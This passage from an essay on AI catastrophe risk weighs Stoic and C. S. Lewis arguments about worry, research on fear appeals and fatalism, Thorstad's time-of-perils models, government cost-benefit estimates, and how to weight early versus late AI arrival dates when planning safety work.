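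That example shows how little the argument from hopeless odds can prove. If work on AI really had so small a chance of success, the money should go to bednets, or to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. A person who gave up on AI for this reason would still have plenty to do. (If the AI catastrophe were due next year, the children saved from malaria would gain only a year of life, so she would have to choose among good works that pay off quickly.)

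The estimate of near-zero odds is also much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 90% chance that Yudkowsky is right and humanity's prospects are 0.01%, and a 10% chance that he is wrong and they are 50%. Her overall estimate is then about 5%, five hundred times higher than his. If a project would add one bit in either case, it raises the chance of survival by about 1.7 percentage points on average, almost all of it from the case where Yudkowsky is wrong. She gives that case the weight she thinks it deserves, which differs from the mistake he warned against, pretending that he is wrong. To find the odds hopeless, she would have to be nearly certain both that the situation looks bad and that her own judgement of it is sound, even though researchers are widely divided on the question.

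MIRI kept working. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research (MIRI, 2024). Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful about changing policy. Its staff had concluded that alignment research was too slow, so they turned to policy work that might gain more time.

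## Worry as a feeling, as attention and as precaution

MIRI's staff grew more pessimistic and kept working. They could do both because worrying about a problem is different from trying to solve it, although everyday language makes the two easy to confuse. A mechanic who tells you to worry about a noise in your car may mean that you should be afraid, listen out for it, or replace the brakes. We can call these distress, attention and precaution. Distress is an unpleasant feeling, attention is time spent following or thinking about a problem, and a precaution is an action that might prevent or reduce the harm.

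Distress can be useless even when a precaution is worthwhile. Imagine two neighbours in old wooden houses. One lies awake thinking about fire but never buys a smoke alarm, while the other fits an alarm and sleeps well. The first neighbour's distress protects nobody, and the alarm works whether or not its owner is afraid. Distress may still have value when precautions are useless. If a man's father is dying of a disease that no treatment can slow, the man's distress is part of loving his father, and it may prompt him to visit while he still can.

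Someone who says that worrying about AI is pointless may be right about distress, since lying awake doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. But inspecting the company could still help, because whether inspections work doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

### Epictetus and Lewis on what we cannot control

The best-known case against distress is in *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus*, which records the teaching of a former slave who became a leading Stoic philosopher around AD 100. Epictetus divides everything into what is up to us, which includes our opinions, desires and actions, and what isn't, which includes our bodies, property and reputations. He thinks people are disturbed by their judgements about events, not by the events themselves. Someone who cares only about what is up to them can therefore never be thwarted.

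Epictetus rejects passivity, though his advice can sound like giving up. The *Handbook* even recommends entering only contests that it is in your power to win, and nobody can be sure of winning one against AI catastrophe. But in *How magnanimity is consistent with care*, a chapter of his *Discourses*, he says that a dice player can't control the throw but is responsible for playing it well. A traveller can choose the captain, the crew and the day of sailing. If a storm then comes, the traveller has done his part, and the ship is the captain's responsibility. If it sinks, the traveller can at least drown without screaming or blaming God. In the next chapter, *Of indifference*, Epictetus warns his pupils not to become negligent because someone has told them that outcomes are indifferent.

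This advice is easy to apply for a person with almost no influence over AI. Once she has voted and perhaps written to her representative, there is little more she can do, and she can have some peace of mind. A safety engineer still has choices to make, since he can decide where to work and how carefully to test a model, though not what his employer does with the results. The head of an AI company can't claim the same peace of mind, because she decides what the company does.

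Epictetus's own reason for staying calm is harder to accept. He holds that nothing outside our will is good or bad, and he tells parents to remind themselves, as they kiss a child, that the child is mortal, so that its death won't disturb them. Few people who want to prevent 8 billion deaths could regard those deaths as neither good nor bad. A weaker argument for calm, which doesn't require them to, is that distress hurts and doesn't by itself lower the risk. This gives us a reason to want to be calm, but it doesn't make us calm. Epictetus counts aversion among the things that are up to us, which is at best partly true, because people often can't stop being afraid when they try.

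People worried about AI also often turn to the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis. In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, Lewis (1948) told readers frightened of nuclear war that they had been sentenced to death before anyone invented the bomb. Scientists had only added one more way to die early to the many that already existed. If the bomb was coming, people should be working, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts when it arrived, not "huddled together like frightened sheep and thinking about bombs".

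How much comfort this offers depends on the size of the extra risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or a little under 1%. A 10% risk of AI catastrophe spread over the next decade would add about 1% a year, roughly doubling the average person's chance of dying in a given year. For a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country, the yearly risk would rise from about 0.1% to 1.1%, and AI would account for most of it.

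Lewis expected his readers to reply that they feared the end of civilisation, not their own deaths. He answered that civilisation would end anyway, because the universe is running down. He compared nature to a sinking ship, but admitted that even on such a ship nobody would be indifferent to news that the boiler might blow up now. That admission weakens his argument considerably. As one reader of an online repost of the essay objected, it matters a good deal if humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner. Likewise, doctors treat children with meningitis even though every child they save will eventually die of something else.

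Lewis's advice about how to spend one's days is better than this argument for it. It suits people with almost no influence, who presumably made up most of his readers in 1948. It doesn't tell people with influence to stop using it, because his list of sensible things to do includes working, and a weapons inspector's work is inspecting weapons. The essay's closing pages are more relevant to powerful people. Lewis argues there that survival isn't worth having unless we can get it by honourable and merciful means, and that a nation determined to survive by any means is especially likely to destroy itself. A company that races to build a dangerous system because it trusts its rivals even less than itself may be making the same mistake.

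### Whether fear moves people to act

Distress would be useful if it led people to take precautions. Psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into following advice, for decades. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in total. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by a modest 0.29 standard deviations. At that effect size, a random person who had seen the frightening message would score higher than a random person who hadn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

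Some theories predict that frightening people without offering them a way out will backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages of this kind were less effective than those that offered a way out, but not harmful. They identified no circumstances in which fear appeals did more harm than good.

A message can reassure people that the recommended action works (response efficacy) or that they are capable of doing it (self-efficacy). *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two separately in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, looking only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals were more effective when they said that the action works, but telling people they could do it made no detectable difference.

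| Fear appeals compared with weaker messages or none | Effect in standard deviations | Chance that someone who saw the fear appeal scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 59% |
| Says that the action works | 0.35 | 60% |
| Doesn't say whether the action works | 0.18 | 55% |
| Says that the action works poorly | 0.23 | 56% |
| About cancer | 0.55 | 65% |
| About the environment or society | 0.06 | 52% |

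Even messages that disparaged the recommended action had a positive effect, which counts against the view that gloomy messages paralyse people. But telling women that breast self-examination is a poor way to detect cancer is very different from telling them that nothing can save them.

Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at 19 comparisons, with 2,166 participants, in which everyone saw a frightening message but only some people's message explained that its advice would work (and usually that they could follow it). The explanation shifted intentions and behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of fear in the main analysis. The estimate is imprecise because the studies are few and mostly small, but it suggests that frightened people respond strongly when they learn that something can be done.

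I would expect only part of this to apply to AI.

About 80% of the messages in that analysis concerned health, and about half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. Nobody can protect himself individually from an AI that kills everyone the way a frightened smoker can protect himself by quitting. The topic in the table closest to AI risk is the environment and society, where fear had almost no effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals work better for actions people take once, such as getting a vaccination, than for those they must repeat. Fear may therefore be better at getting someone to sign a petition than at sustaining a career.

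Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening version of a flipchart didn't increase tetanus vaccination. In an experiment with about 370 people, *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* found that a more threatening article didn't strengthen even the intention to take precautions. But the article raised readers' sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so this was a weak test.

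### When people conclude that nothing will help

Studies of fatalism, the belief that one's actions make little difference, are less encouraging. *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw experts' highest estimate of how infectious the virus was, another saw the lowest, and a control group saw neither. Participants greatly overestimated the danger at first, and the experts' figures only partly corrected them. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to take precautions.

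Giving up on precautions may be a reasonable response to a mistaken belief. If you are sure to catch a virus at work, you gain little by staying away from a party. *Scared Straight or Scared to Death* calls this "rational fatalism" and applies it to HIV in southern Malawi, where people typically think HIV spreads far more easily than it does.

What people hear can also make them more or less fatalistic. In an American experiment by Hayes and Clerk, described in *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, a message that the pandemic was unstoppable increased fatalism, and one about the success of collective efforts reduced it. More fatalistic participants were less inclined to support measures against the virus, according to *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*. Fear and fatalism don't always go together. People in Switzerland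 who were more afraid of COVID-19 tended to be more fatalistic, but in Israel the two were unrelated.

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because no individual can stop it and governments have to do much of the work. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* tested a game in which players chose their own path through a future of climate disasters, and every path ended badly. The game reduced support for climate policies and made people less likely to act. The researchers suspected that hopelessness was the reason, but they hadn't tested this. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* found that many members of the public seemed to grow more pessimistic as they learned about cutting emissions to net zero, perhaps because they thought only the state could do it and didn't trust it to. The study was too small to test that link statistically. Fatalism is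 common online. *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels* classed 29% of user responses about climate change in Spanish-language digital media as catastrophic or fatalistic.

These findings are compatible with research on fear appeals. A warning can cause both fear, which makes the possible loss seem larger, and fatalism, which makes a precaution seem less likely to prevent it. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes a theory that people who feel threatened try to control the danger if they see an effective remedy, and otherwise try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or playing it down.

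Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that headlines about AI catastrophe make people more worried about it. But that worry could lead someone either to write to a politician or to stop reading the news. If the other research is a guide, a warning about AI should include an action that would help. The action must actually help, since false hope would only get people to take useless precautions in place of their distress, which was also useless.

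### Urgency and steady effort

People who work on AI risk disagree about how much urgency they should feel. Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, describes living in both a Slow World, where life goes on as it always has, and a Fast World, which has only a few years left. She thinks people trying to reduce the risk should work in the Fast World but not live in it.

She has several reasons. If she expected everything to end in two years, she would find it harder to share a friend's joy at getting engaged, or to grieve properly for someone she loved. She might also pity everyone with a ten-year plan, which would be arrogant even if she were right. And a person who feels time is running out may spend money or drink in ways they later regret, and miss opportunities whose benefits come later.

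Sarah concedes that this is compartmentalisation and even a form of denial, but it needn't be. Someone whose timeline runs from next year to past the middle of the century already thinks her friend has a fair chance of a long marriage, so she can look forward to it without deceiving herself.

One campaigner for a pause in AI development makes a similar case about activism. She says some activists behave as though refusing to relax were a way of fighting the threat. They get frustrated with protests, which start small and depend on cooperation, and hope instead that a post or video will go viral. Some tell themselves they only need to keep going for three years, because by then they will have succeeded or died, and a few become so exhausted that they see an upside to dying. She prefers a strategy that takes three to six years and brings some benefits along the way.

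A reader objected that this gives up on the scenarios in which AI arrives soonest. She asked in reply whether the people in a hurry were really working on those scenarios, or just panicking and talking themselves out of anything that took time. She added that if nothing could work within three years, people should stop wasting effort on those scenarios.

Her reply is fair to people who are only panicking, but some useful work is quick, and people who pace themselves get less done if AI arrives early. Suppose one engineer works 60 hours a week and burns out after 18 months, while another works 40 hours a week indefinitely. At 50 weeks a year, the first has worked 4,500 hours when she burns out, and the second has worked 3,000. If the decisive events come then, the second engineer has done a third less work than he could have. He catches up after two years and three months, and after five years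 he has worked more than twice as many hours as she did.

So steady effort still helps in the earliest scenarios, though it helps less. A short sprint still makes sense for a task with a known deadline, such as testing a model before its release, if the person can rest afterwards. The pace of work is also separate from the choice of project, so someone working calmly can still choose a project that will produce results next month.

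### When attention is worth paying

Attention can be valuable before there is anything to do, because it may reveal something to do. The man whose father is dying has good reason to look for drug trials while one might still open in time. Once his father is too ill to take part in any trial, reading about them can no longer help.

Suppose a teacher spends 20 hours a year following AI policy. This gives her a 10% chance each year of learning something useful she would otherwise have missed, such as that her representative is undecided about an important bill. If she values that opportunity at 500 hours of her free time, net of the time needed to act on it, the expected benefit is 50 hours, so she gains 30 hours overall. If she read for 300 hours a year and raised the chance only to 15%, the expected benefit would be 75 hours, and she would be 225 hours worse off.

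Paying attention to AI risk has no practical value if nothing you might learn would change what you do, if you would hear the important news anyway, or if you would hear it too late to act. When a forecaster moves his median date by a year, an official planning emergency powers may need to know that week. A nurse who intends to keep nursing whatever the forecast doesn't need to know, although she may find the subject interesting. If she would join a protest or change her vote, she could read a summary once a month, or ask a friend who follows the subject to tell her when there is something she can do.

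## Whether a higher risk makes reducing it more or less valuable

A higher risk of AI catastrophe does not necessarily make reducing that risk more valuable. The benefit of a precaution is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss avoided, and a higher risk can go with a smaller loss. The loss stays about the same if we count only the 8 billion people now alive. If we also count everyone who might live later, it depends on how long humanity would last after escaping this catastrophe, and whatever makes this century dangerous may make later ones dangerous too.

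### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad worked out the consequences in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and in a later version, *High risk, low reward*. He starts from a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same total risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century, and nothing after extinction has any value.

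Call the expected value of the whole future *V*. With probability 1 − *r*, humanity survives this century, gains *v* and then faces exactly the same prospects again. So *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), and solving for *V* gives:

**expected value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r***

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* + *V*, which comes to *v*/*r*, so the gain is:

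***f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v***

The risk cancels out. If *v* is 1, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of survival by 0.02. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.1 centuries. If the risk is 2%, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.002, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1 centuries.

Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering it by 0.1 points is worth 0.5 centuries if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005 centuries if it is 20%, because at that level humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

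Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing the risk of extinction has astronomical value, far more than fighting poverty or disease. In this model, even eliminating all of this century's risk gains only one century. That is small compared with the trillions of lives some philosophers hope for, but a tenth of a century for 8 billion people is still 80 billion years of life.

He also tries assumptions more favourable to his opponents. If each century is worth more than the last, with the second worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.5 centuries at a risk of 20% and 50 centuries at 0.2%. Growth therefore helps the case of people who think the future is fairly safe much more than that of people who think it is dangerous. If every century is worth the same, cutting the risk by 10% in all of them, which hardly anyone claims to be able to do, gains five-ninths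 of a century at a risk of 20%.

### If the danger passes

Many people who think the risk is high now expect it to fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous stretch a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. Suppose that the risk falls to *r*′ per century after this one and stays there. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*′ instead of *v*/*r*, and the gain from the same action becomes:

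***f* × *r* × *v*/*r*′**

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 10% gains 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 centuries, 200 times as much as before. The gain now also depends on the size of this century's risk, and at 2% it would be only 2 centuries. So a person who expects safety after this century is right to think that greater danger makes the work more valuable.

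The result depends heavily on how soon the danger ends. Thorstad calculated the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10% when the 20% risk lasts for several centuries before falling to 0.1%. The one-century case in the first row below is an addition to Thorstad's calculations.

| Length of the dangerous period | Gain from the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 |
| 2 centuries | 16 |
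| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 |

(His text gives 160 centuries for the two-century case, but his own formula and table give 16.)

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so she should spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does and would be better off enjoying the days he has.

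Between these extremes, a higher risk makes cutting it by a given fraction more valuable only up to a point. If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, counting this one, and most of the value lies beyond it, the cut is most valuable when the risk per century is 1/*N*. If *N* is 10, raising the estimated risk from 10% to 20% per century lowers the value of the cut by about 30%.

### Whether the risk could fall so far

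A fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown why it should happen. People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Thorstad examines three reasons for optimism.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad complains that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would help, and he considers international unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone on Earth, it would have 20 times as many people to protect. It might then take extinction up to 20 times as seriously, but even that would fall well short of what the optimist needs.

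The second reason is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while people worried about AI or engineered pandemics blame technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, although each country would prefer to let others pay for safety. And safety technology can be dangerous, since a system for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it.

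Finally, some people hope to settle other planets. That would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a superintelligent machine that had already taken over Earth.

Thorstad mentions the possibility that matters most here only in a footnote, saying that it is too large a question for the paper. AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that a superintelligence with the right aims could help countries avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. An AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity would presumably also be powerful enough to protect it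 if its aims were right. Someone who fears an AI takeover therefore has more reason than most to expect humanity to be safe if it survives the arrival of such an AI.

On the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025, Thorstad discussed his case against the hypothesis that AI will improve faster and faster until it is far more intelligent than people. Anyone convinced by it should be less hopeful that AI will end the time of perils, but usually also less afraid of an AI takeover.

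There are better reasons to doubt that AI would bring lasting safety. Several companies and countries might each have a well-behaved system, and any of them could build a worse one the following year. An entity able to suppress every threat might itself become a permanent tyranny. Even if AI were safe, other risks would remain. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists ignoring such background risks among the common errors in this kind of calculation. Balfour's Pascal was correcting the same error when he divided his expected benefit by 100.

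Nobody has to be sure that the risk will fall, however. In a passage that *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes, Nick Beckstead says it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. The expected gain from the 10% cut is then:

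**0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.09 centuries**

Almost all of it comes from the hopeful case. This is a sound reply to anyone who takes the constant-risk model as settled, but it is hard to know when to stop adding hopeful cases. A 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century would add another 200 centuries, and a smaller chance of an even safer future could add more. People who think Pascal should have refused the mugger have reason to be uneasy about resting their case on the least likely of these futures.

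### Counting only people now alive

Someone who counts only people alive today can largely ignore the dispute over distant centuries. The loss is about 8 billion lives, whatever the risk in 2500. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth saves 160 million lives in expectation and cutting a 2% risk by a tenth saves 16 million, so the same fractional cut is more valuable when the risk is higher. The risk that matters is the risk over the next few decades, because most people now alive will be dead by the end of the century anyway.

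These stakes can be enough to justify government action. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the methods that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They estimate that a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, would cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

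The weak point is the estimate that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible, but it isn't a measurement. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the benefit to Americans now alive would be about $260 billion, and the programme would fail the test if only their interests counted. The AI part could be justified by a much smaller reduction. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 50,000.

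The Stanford economist Charles Jones came to a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk was justified even without placing any value on future generations. This result also depends on the spending being effective.

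Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to be justified by its benefits to people alive today. He disputes the much larger benefits that people claim it has for the distant future.

Counting only present people doesn't always favour caution, though. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could raise that to 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't claim that only existing people matter, and he leaves future generations for later work.

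The 97% limit depends on valuing the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Someone who thought 1,400 years of life only twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of at most 50%. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the limit would be 33% even for someone who valued every year equally.

Most safety proposals would delay superintelligence rather than forbid it. In Bostrom's models that allow for delay, the best wait is usually no more than a few years, and is longer only when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. But he assumes a constant death rate before the launch. For people to have 40 years left on average, that rate must be 2.5% a year, about three times the share of the world's population that actually dies each year. At 2.5%, a year's delay that cut the risk of annihilation from 20% to 18% would roughly break even. At the actual death rate, the same delay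 would add about 20 years to the average person's expected life.

### When the outcome is in the balance

The examples so far assumed that an action removes a tenth of the risk, however high the risk is. Some people who plan work on AI safety think that the effect of effort varies with the odds, and is greatest when success and failure are about equally likely. They picture the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat when success is almost impossible, steep in the middle and nearly flat again when success is almost certain. The standard formula for such a curve is:

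**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)**

Here *x* is the amount of effort, measured from the point at which the odds are even. If *P* is the chance of success, the slope of the curve is *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at either 1% or 99%. A small extra effort therefore does about 25 times as much in the middle. Each unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor, as Yudkowsky's bits of dignity do. An effort that improves the odds by a tenth has these effects:

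| Chance of success before | Chance afterwards | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 | 7.9 million |
| 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 | 190 million |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 | 7.2 million |

The curve would have this shape if making AI safe took a fixed but unknown amount of work, and humanity survived as long as it finished in time. An extra month of work would then change the outcome only if the required total fell within that month. Suppose the plausible totals cluster symmetrically around one value. The extra month is most likely to change the outcome when the work already done is close to that value, which is also when the chance of success is about 50%.

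The curve is different if the odds of success are proportional to the number of people working on the problem, and 1,000 people would make the odds even. Ten people would have about a 1% chance, and an eleventh would add 0.1 percentage points. Adding one person to the 1,000 would add only 0.025 points. This curve has no flat stretch at the bottom, and the first recruits do the most good because they take the easiest and most useful jobs.

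The value of one more person therefore depends on why the chance of success is low. If hardly anyone is working on the problem, another person may add more than at even odds. But if 1,000 people are already working on it and the chance is still only 1% because the problem is 99 times harder, another person adds about 0.001 percentage points, a twenty-fifth of what they would add at even odds. Nobody has measured which of these curves describes AI safety, and different kinds of work may well follow different ones.

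Even if the curve is S-shaped, effort is worth most at even odds only when the stakes don't shrink as the risk rises. If the same risk recurs every century, as in Thorstad's simple model, the probability gained is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*) and survival is worth *v*/*r*. The product is (1 − *r*)*v*, so effort steadily loses value as the risk grows. For someone who counts only present people, or who expects the danger to end with this century, the stakes are fixed and the peak stays at 50%. The peak is broad, so an hour of work at a risk of 10% or 90% is still worth more than a third of what it would be worth at 50%. For someone who raised her estimate from 20% to 80%, the value would not change.

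## How much weight early and late arrival dates deserve

The same work can do far more good if AI arrives on one date than on another, so someone who thinks it could arrive any time from next year to after mid-century has to decide which dates to prepare for. The most probable date isn't always the best choice. A householder who expects a storm next month but sees a one in five chance of one tonight should close her shutters this evening, because she will still have weeks to prepare for the later one.

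People who work on AI risk use the word "leverage" for the expected impact of an effort if AI arrives on a given date. When the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that the lower risk helps to secure. Multiplying again by the probability of the date gives the weight it deserves:

**weight = probability of the date × reduction in risk × value of the future secured**

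Suppose a researcher gives AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2036, and thinks the future would be equally valuable in both cases. If her work would cut the risk by 4 percentage points in 2028 but only 1 point in 2036, the weight is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for 2028 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for 2036. She should aim at 2028, although it is only a third as likely. If her work would cut the risk by only 2 points in 2028, that date's weight would fall to 0.4 and she should aim at 2036. If a project would help on both dates, she can add the two products.

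### The case for early dates

If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's work will be a larger share of the total. Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, when almost everyone in the field thought AI was much more likely to come late than soon. He compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at it arriving in the 50 years after that.

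His model assumes that the amount of work needed could be almost anything across several orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the total effort is then about equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. Going from 100 researchers to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher does ten times as much good in the smaller group. Cotton-Barratt also allowed for what he called nearsightedness, which means that we can see what a near problem needs more clearly than what a distant one needs. His comparison multiplies three ratios:

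**value of early work ÷ value of late work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total late effort ÷ total early effort)**

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late, and the problem would eventually receive ten times as much effort if arrival was late. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival, even though late arrival was more than four times as likely.

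This ignores that work done today may attract more people later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that someone who raises the total work done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher for good, because recruits bring in further recruits. The relevant ratio then compares how much work each problem has already received. The median answer was that the late problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late work was worth about one and a half times as much as early work.

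Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. His colleagues' estimates varied so widely that combining their lowest figures in the first model makes early work 0.12 times as valuable as late work, while combining their highest makes it 153 times as valuable. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people were perhaps neglecting early dates.

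The probabilities have changed a lot since 2015. His 20-year period ends in 2035, and several of the forecasts described earlier have medians before then. If early and late arrival were equally likely and nothing else had changed, even the second model would favour early work by three to one. But many more people now plan for AI arriving within a few years, so one more person doing so adds less value.

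Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, still gives more weight to early dates. He argues that if AI arrives soon, we probably know which companies and countries will build it, and roughly how, so we can aim our efforts more precisely. He also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, and that work aimed at early dates tends to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late dates does if AI comes early.

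Greenblatt thinks work can still be useful after powerful AI arrives. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028, and 50% by March 2031. But he assigns only 15% of the importance of decisions about AI to the years before 2029, and 40% to the period after 2036. People who survive the arrival of such systems will still have to decide what to do with them.

Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, the Multiplier post mentioned earlier, adjusts these shares for leverage. Its author, who works for a large funder of AI safety, counted work before 2029 as three times as effective as work from 2029 through 2036, and work after 2036 as a third as effective as work in that middle period. The last column below multiplies each share by its period's effectiveness and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

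| Period | Share of important decisions | Effectiveness of work | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The adjustment gives the years before 2029 the largest share instead of the smallest. The author took the multipliers from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and admitted they might be completely wrong. If work before 2029 were only 1.5 times as effective, that period's share would fall to 28%, slightly below the share for 2029–2032.

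### Whether greater danger favours early dates

Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that even if early arrival is more dangerous, whether early dates deserve more effort depends on how high the risk is overall. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, with a 5% risk. The total risk is 10%, and 6 percentage points of it come from early arrival. An optimist who wants to prevent catastrophes should therefore focus on early arrival, where most of them would happen, an approach Delaney compares to firefighting.

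If the risk is 99% when AI arrives early and 70% when it arrives late, then AI arrives late in almost every future in which humanity survives. Delaney thinks a pessimist might do better to improve the odds of survival if AI arrives late, a strategy Ladish called "playing to your outs".

On the S-shaped curve from the previous section, the effect of a small effort is proportional to the risk multiplied by the chance of survival. The optimist's effort does about 4.4 times as much good if AI arrives early (0.30 × 0.70 against 0.05 × 0.95), enough to just outweigh early arrival being a quarter as likely as late arrival. The pessimist's effort does about 21 times as much good if AI arrives late, which is also more likely. So the two can agree that early arrival is more dangerous and still have good reason to prepare for different dates.

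### The case for later dates

More time allows money, staff and knowledge to grow. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor note that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. People would also understand the problem better, since researchers have publicly analysed some of the dangers in depth only in the last few years, including that of a small group using AI to seize a country.

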